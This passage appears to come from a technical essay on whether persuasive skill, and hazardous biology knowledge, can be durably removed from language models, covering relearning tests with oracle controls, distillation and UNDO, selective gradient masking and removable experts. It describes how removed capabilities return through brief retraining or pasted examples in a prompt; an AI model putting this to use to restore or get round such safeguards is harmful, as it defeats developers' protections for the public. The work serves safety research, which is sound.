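The small model nearly doubled its effect on the listener it had trained with. It also did better with two others, so it had learned more than how to exploit one model's weaknesses. With a single message, its effect on the Llama listener rose only from −0.01 to 0.03. It remained well behind DeepSeek-R1 on Llama, but came fairly close on Mistral, which was easy to persuade.

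Cheng and You recruited 45 people to read 149 conversations and judge whether the listener's changes of position were reasonable, but the study did not test persuasion on humans. The gains might not carry over to people, because language models predict poorly which arguments will change people's minds. The *Levers* experiments did measure human attitudes, and there, training models to imitate persuasive conversations added almost nothing to their persuasiveness.

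If the result does hold for people, it weakens the case for unlearning persuasion in openly released models. Someone could train the skill into a small open model that had never been especially persuasive, and would have little need to recover what a developer had removed. The relearning test would also depend more on its control, because reinforcement learning might raise an unlearned model's score by a similar amount whether or not the old skill had survived.

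### Measuring recovery against a control

A simple measure of recovery is the share of the lost ability that returns:

recovery = (score after retraining − score after unlearning) / (original score − score after unlearning)

Suppose a model originally moves people's attitudes by 10 points. Unlearning reduces this to 3, and brief training on persuasive letters raises it to 9. Recovery is (9 − 3) / (10 − 3), or about 86 per cent, which looks like strong evidence of suppression.

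Suppose that an oracle model, trained from the start without persuasive text, also scores 3, and that after the same training it scores 8. It has gained 5 of the 7 points, or about 71 per cent. The oracle had no persuasive skill to recover, so its gain must come from the letters. The unlearned model gained one-seventh more than the oracle, about 14 percentage points, and only that difference suggests that it had retained anything.

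That difference corresponds to one point on the attitude scale. Detecting it would take 2 × 7.84 × 625 / 1 = 9,800 people in each group, by the formula for comparing two models with a standard deviation of 25 points. Adjusting for people's earlier opinions might halve that number. An experiment of ordinary size could easily show that persuasion had returned without showing why.

The amount of retraining matters too. With very little, neither model would improve, and with enough, both might return to 10 points. Michaud and colleagues could choose a retraining period too short for their small networks to learn the composite task from nothing. Nobody knows how short that period would have to be for persuasion, so researchers would have to compare the models after several amounts of training. An earlier and steeper rise in the unlearned model's score would be better evidence of suppression than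 the final score.

Obtaining the control is harder still, since researchers would have to train an oracle for persuasion without a large share of ordinary writing. In a more practical experiment, they would save a copy of a model, give the model persuasive post-training, and then try to remove the added skill by unlearning. They would then retrain both the unlearned model and the saved copy on the same letters. The saved copy would still have whatever persuasive skill it learned from general text, so this would test only the removal of what post-training had added. Deeb and Roger's concern that recently added material is easier to unlearn permanently would also apply.

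Retraining on neutral text would help show whether the skill survived unlearning or was learned again. If meeting notices and street-party invitations restored most of a model's persuasive effect, the retraining probably didn't teach it the skill. The control would still need the same training, because these texts might improve its layout or fluency. If only persuasive letters restored the effect, either explanation would still be possible.

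Researchers should score each model by its effect on people's attitudes, since *Emergent Persuasion* shows how easily attempts to persuade can increase on their own. They should test speeches and conversations as well as letters, in case retraining restores the skill only in a familiar format.

For a developer deciding whether to release the weights, the size of the recovery may matter more than its cause. In the invented case, anyone could raise the unlearned model from 3 points to 9 with brief training. Perfect removal, which Deeb and Roger treat as the stronger guarantee, would lower the score after training only to 8. Methods such as distillation may make removal last longer, but at best they could bring the model down to the oracle's level.

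## Distillation and separated training as ways to make removal last

Unlearned skills tend to come back quickly because the original weights still hold much of what produced them. A developer could avoid this by training fresh weights to imitate the unlearned model, or by confining the unwanted skill to separate weights and deleting those before release. Researchers have used these approaches to remove a language, two kinds of arithmetic and knowledge of biology, and the removal lasted longer than with ordinary unlearning. To remove persuasion, a developer would still have to decide which writing counts as persuasive.

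### Why matching an oracle's outputs is not enough

Distillation trains one model, the student, to reproduce the outputs of another, the teacher. At each position in a text, the teacher gives every possible next token v a probability p(v), and the student gives it q(v). Training reduces the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two:

D = sum over all tokens v of p(v) · log(p(v) / q(v))

This is zero when the two models give identical probabilities.

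Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, used distillation to test an idealised form of unlearning. They trained a model with about 100 million weights on equal amounts of English and Korean, and an oracle of the same size on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to match the oracle's outputs on both languages until the divergence was close to zero, so that it responded to Korean text almost exactly like a model that had never seen any. They repeated this with a model of about 300 million weights that could add, subtract, multiply and divide, using an oracle that had never seen multiplication or division.

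Next, they retrained the models on the missing material for 500 steps, or about 8 million tokens for Korean and 2 million for arithmetic. They tried ten learning rates and recorded the best recovery at each point. The models that had kept their old weights relearned much faster than the oracles. Students that started from random weights and were trained to match the same outputs relearned at about the oracles' speed. Two models can therefore behave almost identically and still differ greatly in what their weights hold. Similarly, a model that changed nobody's attitudes in an experiment might still retain its persuasive skill.

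Developers rarely have an oracle to copy, so Lee and colleagues also used ordinary unlearned models as teachers. They made these with gradient difference, RMU and MaxEnt, which trains a model to give all possible next tokens similar probabilities on forget text. The teachers relearned quickly, but students trained from random weights to imitate them relearned much more slowly, in some cases nearly as slowly as a model trained on filtered data. This approach also needs far fewer labels than filtering, because unlearning used labels for less than 0.01 per cent of the training data and distillation needed none.

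How well the student resisted relearning seemed to depend on how cleanly its teacher had separated the two abilities. The original arithmetic model answered about 87 per cent of problems correctly, whichever operation they used. After unlearning with MaxEnt, it scored 80 per cent on addition and subtraction and 1.3 per cent on multiplication and division. After RMU, the scores were 62 and 6.8 per cent, and the student trained from that model resisted relearning less well.

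### UNDO: unlearn, add noise, distil

Training a student from random weights can take about as many steps as the original training. Lee and colleagues therefore developed a cheaper version called UNDO (Unlearn-Noise-Distill-on-Outputs), which has three steps:

1. Apply an existing unlearning method. The result is the teacher, with weights θ.
2. Make a damaged copy of the teacher with weights θ′ = (1 − α)θ + αβN. Here N is a set of random numbers like the starting weights of a new network, α (between 0 and 1) sets how much of the teacher's weights to replace, and β sets the size of the noise.
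3. Distil the teacher into the damaged copy until the copy regains 95 per cent of the teacher's performance on the retain set, or has gone through the training data once.

For example, if α is 0.6, β is 0.1 and the random number is 0.2, a weight of 0.5 becomes 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.212. Most of the damage comes from shrinking the old weight, and in the experiments α mattered much more than β. The damage affects every ability in the copy, including the suppressed one, but distillation repairs only the abilities the teacher still shows.

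A larger α makes the removal more durable, but the repair takes more compute. For Korean, durability rose roughly in line with compute, and even an α of 0.2 helped noticeably. For multiplication and division, durability improved meaningfully only when α reached about 0.55. At its strongest setting, UNDO matched the durability of a model retrained from scratch on perfectly filtered data, with 60 to 80 per cent of the compute. That figure is based on the number of training steps, and a distillation step also involves running the teacher, so the real saving may be smaller.

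The result on hazardous knowledge was less impressive. Lee and colleagues applied UNDO to Gemma-2-2B, a model with about 2 billion weights that Google had trained on 2 trillion tokens. They did not have the original training data and could afford to distil on only 300 million tokens, or 0.015 per cent as many. This was too little to repair heavy damage, as the model's MMLU scores show:

| α | MMLU after distillation (%) |
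|---|---|
| 0 (original model) | 55 |
| 0.25 | 49 |
| 0.35 | 37 |
| 0.6 | 25 (same as guessing) |

They therefore set α to 0.25. In tests with seven kinds of retraining, UNDO slowed the return of hazardous biology and cybersecurity knowledge after unlearning with either MaxEnt or RMU. However, it lowered MMLU scores by about 5 points on average, and some competing methods balanced durability and general ability at least as well overall.

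Lee and colleagues expect companies with more compute and the original data to do better. That is plausible, but with α at 0.6, the small models needed 20 to 35 per cent of their training data to recover. The same share for Gemma would be 400 to 700 billion tokens, more than a thousand times what the researchers used.

### What a student would learn from a less persuasive teacher

Distillation copies whatever the teacher still does. Suppose a developer trained a teacher to refuse requests for campaign letters and then distilled it on ordinary web text, which includes speeches and product reviews. The teacher would probably still predict the next words of a speech well, and the student would learn the skill from those predictions. To avoid this, the developer would need a teacher that is bad at predicting persuasive text, as the MaxEnt teacher was at predicting Korean.

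The MaxEnt teacher could lose Korean and stay good at English because the two languages have little in common. A teacher that had unlearned campaign letters would still have to predict explanations well, including the places where a writer picks a telling number or answers a likely objection. From the explanations, the student would learn these techniques, which seem to account for much of a model's persuasive effect.

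The student would also copy any damage to the teacher's prose. If unlearning had made the teacher put its main point last, the student would learn to do the same. UNDO's stopping rule also allows a further loss of up to 5 per cent. A developer could repair the prose by training the student on good human writing, but much of that writing is persuasive.

The experiments on hazardous knowledge suggest one way to make a better teacher. Most unlearning methods did poorly with the texts published alongside WMDP. Lee and colleagues suspect that the forget and retain texts differed in many incidental ways, which let a method succeed on the training text without changing the model's answers to the test questions. So they had a language model turn both sets into questions and answers in the same format. Pairs of persuasive and neutral texts would also need to be matched in format and other incidental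 features.

Distillation is more promising for a model with a narrow purpose. Companies already distil large models into small ones to save money. A company making a small programming assistant could start the student from random weights and distil it only on code and technical documentation. The student would then see little persuasive writing, even if the teacher can write persuasively.

### Selective gradient masking

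A developer who is training a model from scratch can try to keep an unwanted ability separate from the start. In December 2025, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, introduced selective gradient masking, or SGTM. It sets aside a few neurons and attention heads in each layer for the unwanted material and treats each kind of training text differently:

| Training text | How the model processes it | Weights that training may change |
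|---|---|---|
| Labelled as unwanted | With the whole network | Only the set-aside weights |
| Labelled as wanted | With the set-aside weights at zero | Only the other weights |
| Unlabelled | With the whole network | All weights |

The training in the second row teaches the rest of the network to work without the set-aside weights. After training, the developer permanently sets those weights to zero.

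The researchers first tested this on a model with 64 million weights, trained on children's stories in English and Spanish. In each layer, they reserved one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 2,048 neurons for Spanish. To imitate labelling mistakes, they left some of the Spanish stories unlabelled.

They then measured how much Spanish had leaked into the other weights:

leakage = (Spanish tokens that would teach an ordinary model equally well) / (unlabelled Spanish tokens)

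With 20 per cent of the Spanish unlabelled, the model saw 144 million unlabelled Spanish tokens. After the deletion, it predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model trained on English plus 965,000 tokens of Spanish, so leakage was about 0.7 per cent. For data filtering, leakage is 100 per cent by definition, because every story the filter misses trains the whole model. SGTM's leakage stayed below 2 per cent even when 40 per cent of the Spanish was unlabelled, and it fell as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million weights.

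The likely explanation is an effect called absorption. Once the set-aside weights have begun to handle Spanish, an unlabelled Spanish story mostly changes those weights. Gradient measurements supported this, since unlabelled Spanish produced much larger relative changes in the set-aside weights than English did. But both languages produced updates of similar size in the other weights, so size cannot be the whole explanation. Shilov and colleagues think the direction of the updates probably matters too.

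The second experiment used English Wikipedia and a model with 254 million weights. The unwanted subject was biology, which made up 3.7 per cent of the text. Each article got a single label from Wikipedia's own topic classifier, so an article on medicine could contain a good deal of unlabelled biology. For comparison, the researchers trained one model with a weak filter, which removed only biology articles, and another with a strict filter, which also removed articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment.

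They expressed each loss of ability as a compute penalty. A 38 per cent penalty means the model predicted a kind of text only as well as an ordinary model trained with 38 per cent less compute.

| Method | Biology (%) | Medicine, chemistry and environment (%) | Culture, geography and history (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak filter | 95 | 7 | −10 |
| Strict filter | 96 | 67 | −15 |
| SGTM | 99 | 38 | 5 |

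The filters have negative penalties in the last column because those models trained on more text about other subjects in place of the biology. SGTM removed the most biology knowledge with little loss of general knowledge, but it considerably reduced knowledge of neighbouring subjects.

The removal was also durable. In a relearning test on a mixture of biology and other text, a model treated with RMU matched an ordinary model's performance on biology after 13 million tokens of biology. The model with the weak filter needed 85 million, and the SGTM model and the one with the strict filter each needed 92 million, about two-thirds of all the biology in the dataset. However, some of the SGTM model's loss of biology knowledge was shallow. It recovered faster at first than a weakly filtered model of equal general ability, although the two later followed the same course.

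Shilov and colleagues call their results a proof of concept. Their models were too small for a meaningful WMDP test, so they measured how well each model predicted text, which may not show what it can do with its knowledge. They also note that one training run can produce two models, a complete one for approved users and a reduced one for everyone else. In the standard version, however, even the complete model was poor at biology, with a penalty of 85 per cent. A looser version cut the complete model's penalty to 30 per cent, and the penalty after the deletion was still 88 per cent.

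### Removable experts in a model that already exists

SGTM cannot help a developer whose model has finished training. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (Jin, Ma and colleagues, October 2026) adapts the idea to existing mixture-of-experts models. Each layer of such a model contains many small networks, called experts, and a router that picks a few of them for each token. The paper's method, REX, adds new experts, moves hazardous knowledge into them and then removes those experts.

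To choose what to copy into the new experts, the researchers count how often the router picks each existing expert i:

Δᵢ = (share of hazardous tokens that use expert i) − (share of general tokens that use it)

In each layer, the researchers copy the eight experts with the largest differences and weaken the originals by multiplying their weights by a factor between 0.3 and 0.7. Training then follows rules like SGTM's, under which hazardous text can change only the new experts and the router, and general text only the old experts and the router. Extra loss terms train the router to send hazardous tokens to the new experts and general tokens elsewhere. In four of the six tests, they left the copied experts untrained, so the separation came entirely from changes to the router and the old experts.

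Jin and colleagues remove the new experts, then use a light round of RMU to clean up what remains. The table shows three models' accuracy on WMDP's biology questions. The further training used 250 million tokens of general instructions.

| Stage | Qwen3.5 (%) | Intern-S2 (%) | Gemma 4 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 83.2 | 83.4 | 78.9 |
| New experts removed | 62.9 | 64.3 | 70.2 |
| Experts removed, then RMU | 32.4 | 29.6 | 33.6 |
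| Further training with the experts put back, then removed again | 42.8 | 55.0 | 41.3 |
| Further training without the experts | 63.0 | 64.6 | 55.7 |
| Standard RMU without REX, then further training | 78.3 | 82.0 | 60.8 |

REX protects a model best while its developer still has the new experts. During further training, the router can send hazardous tokens to those experts, and the developer can then remove the experts and whatever they have learned. The fifth row shows what would happen if someone downloaded the public model, which lacks those experts, and trained it. The model again answered well over half the biology questions correctly, though REX still did better than standard RMU.

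The further training also excluded life-science material, so these figures cover ordinary training, not a deliberate attempt to restore the knowledge. On Qwen3.5, removal and clean-up lowered the MMLU score from 82.4 to 77.2 per cent. Most of the MMLU losses from removing biology were in biology and health subjects.

The first difficulty with persuasion would be choosing which experts to copy. The choice works only if some experts handle a much larger share of the unwanted text than of other text. An expert that processes 9 per cent of the tokens in virology papers and 2 per cent elsewhere is an obvious candidate. If the best candidate for persuasion handled 4 per cent of the tokens in campaign letters and 3 per cent in explanations, copying it would mostly copy ordinary writing. Anyone with an open mixture-of-experts model could measure these shares in an afternoon, so it would be sensible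 to do this first.

The clean-up is also difficult. On all three models, RMU removed more of the biology knowledge than removing the experts did, but it barely reduced toxic language and would probably do no better against persuasion.

### Labelling persuasive text

SGTM and REX both depend on sorting text into wanted and unwanted material, which is difficult even for hazardous biology. Shilov and colleagues cite a filter that caught 98 per cent of the hazardous documents, but only 44 per cent of the documents it flagged were hazardous. Using it meant discarding more than 8 per cent of the training data.

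Persuasive text is harder to label because it overlaps with explanation, fiction and advice. A gardening column might read: "Plant garlic before the first frost. Spring bulbs come up half the size, and you'll have waited until August to find out." This is advice, but the second sentence is also an argument for following it. In a novel, a prisoner's plea is meant to persuade a judge, but it may also move the reader. A leaflet on blood pressure that lists the risks of stopping the tablets both explains the treatment and gives the patient a reason to continue.

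Labelling sentences instead of whole documents would help with the prisoner's plea, but not with the leaflet, where the same sentence informs and persuades. Annotators would also disagree, as GPT-4 and a human often did when they labelled the appeals in the probing experiment.

SGTM also needs text that is clearly free of the unwanted material, to teach the rest of the network to work without the set-aside weights. In the Wikipedia experiment, this text was a tenth of the articles on subjects other than biology. For persuasion, a developer could be confident about computer code and bus timetables, but these would not teach the network to write good prose with the set-aside weights at zero. Essays and explanations would, but training on them would also put any persuasion they contain into the weights that the developer meant to keep.

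### Whether partial labels could be enough

The best reply to the labelling problem is that the developer may need to label only the obvious cases, such as advertisements, campaign speeches and fundraising letters. If absorption works for persuasion, the set-aside weights would also absorb the persuasive parts of unlabelled columns, leaflets and novels. In the Spanish experiment, absorption worked with 40 per cent of the material unlabelled.

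The Wikipedia experiment is a closer parallel, because biology was mixed into articles on other subjects. SGTM removed more biology than the strict filter and kept more knowledge of medicine, chemistry and the environment. It apparently learned some of what those articles taught about their own subjects, but less of their biology than the weakly filtered model did. A developer would want roughly the same result from training on a persuasive explanation.

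Absorption may be weaker for persuasion, though. Every sentence of an unlabelled Spanish story contains Spanish words, which the set-aside weights have already learned to handle. An unlabelled opinion column uses much the same words as a news report, so the network may process both with the same weights. The set-aside weights could also absorb too much of the skills related to persuasion. In the Wikipedia experiment, the penalty on neighbouring subjects was 38 per cent. Persuasion's neighbours are explanation, fiction and advice, which make up much of what people ask a model to write.

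Even a low rate of leakage could matter, because persuasive text is so common. Suppose a developer trains a model on a trillion tokens, a fifth of them persuasive, and the labels catch 80 per cent of those. That leaves 40 billion persuasive tokens unlabelled. If leakage is 1 per cent, the model learns as much about persuasion as an ordinary model would from 400 million tokens, which is more than 3,000 books. Leakage might be lower in a larger model, because it fell with size in the Spanish experiment, but nobody has measured it in a model anywhere near that scale.

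Researchers could test absorption with little compute by repeating the Wikipedia experiment with speeches and opinion columns as the unwanted material, half of them unlabelled. They would measure how well the reduced model predicted new speeches, explanations and stories. A model of that size writes too poorly to persuade anyone, so the test would show only whether the network can keep persuasive text separate from the rest.

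Even if the separation were perfect, the model would still have the language and facts that persuasion uses, and brief training might teach it to combine them again. The Korean oracle relearned slowly partly because it had to start with the vocabulary. An oracle for persuasion would already have that knowledge, so it would probably learn much faster.

Some users might not need to retrain the model. Shilov and colleagues expect that users could get around SGTM, as they can with data filtering, by supplying the missing information in the prompt. A user would first have to find the missing biology information, but for persuasion they could paste in three good fundraising letters and ask for another.
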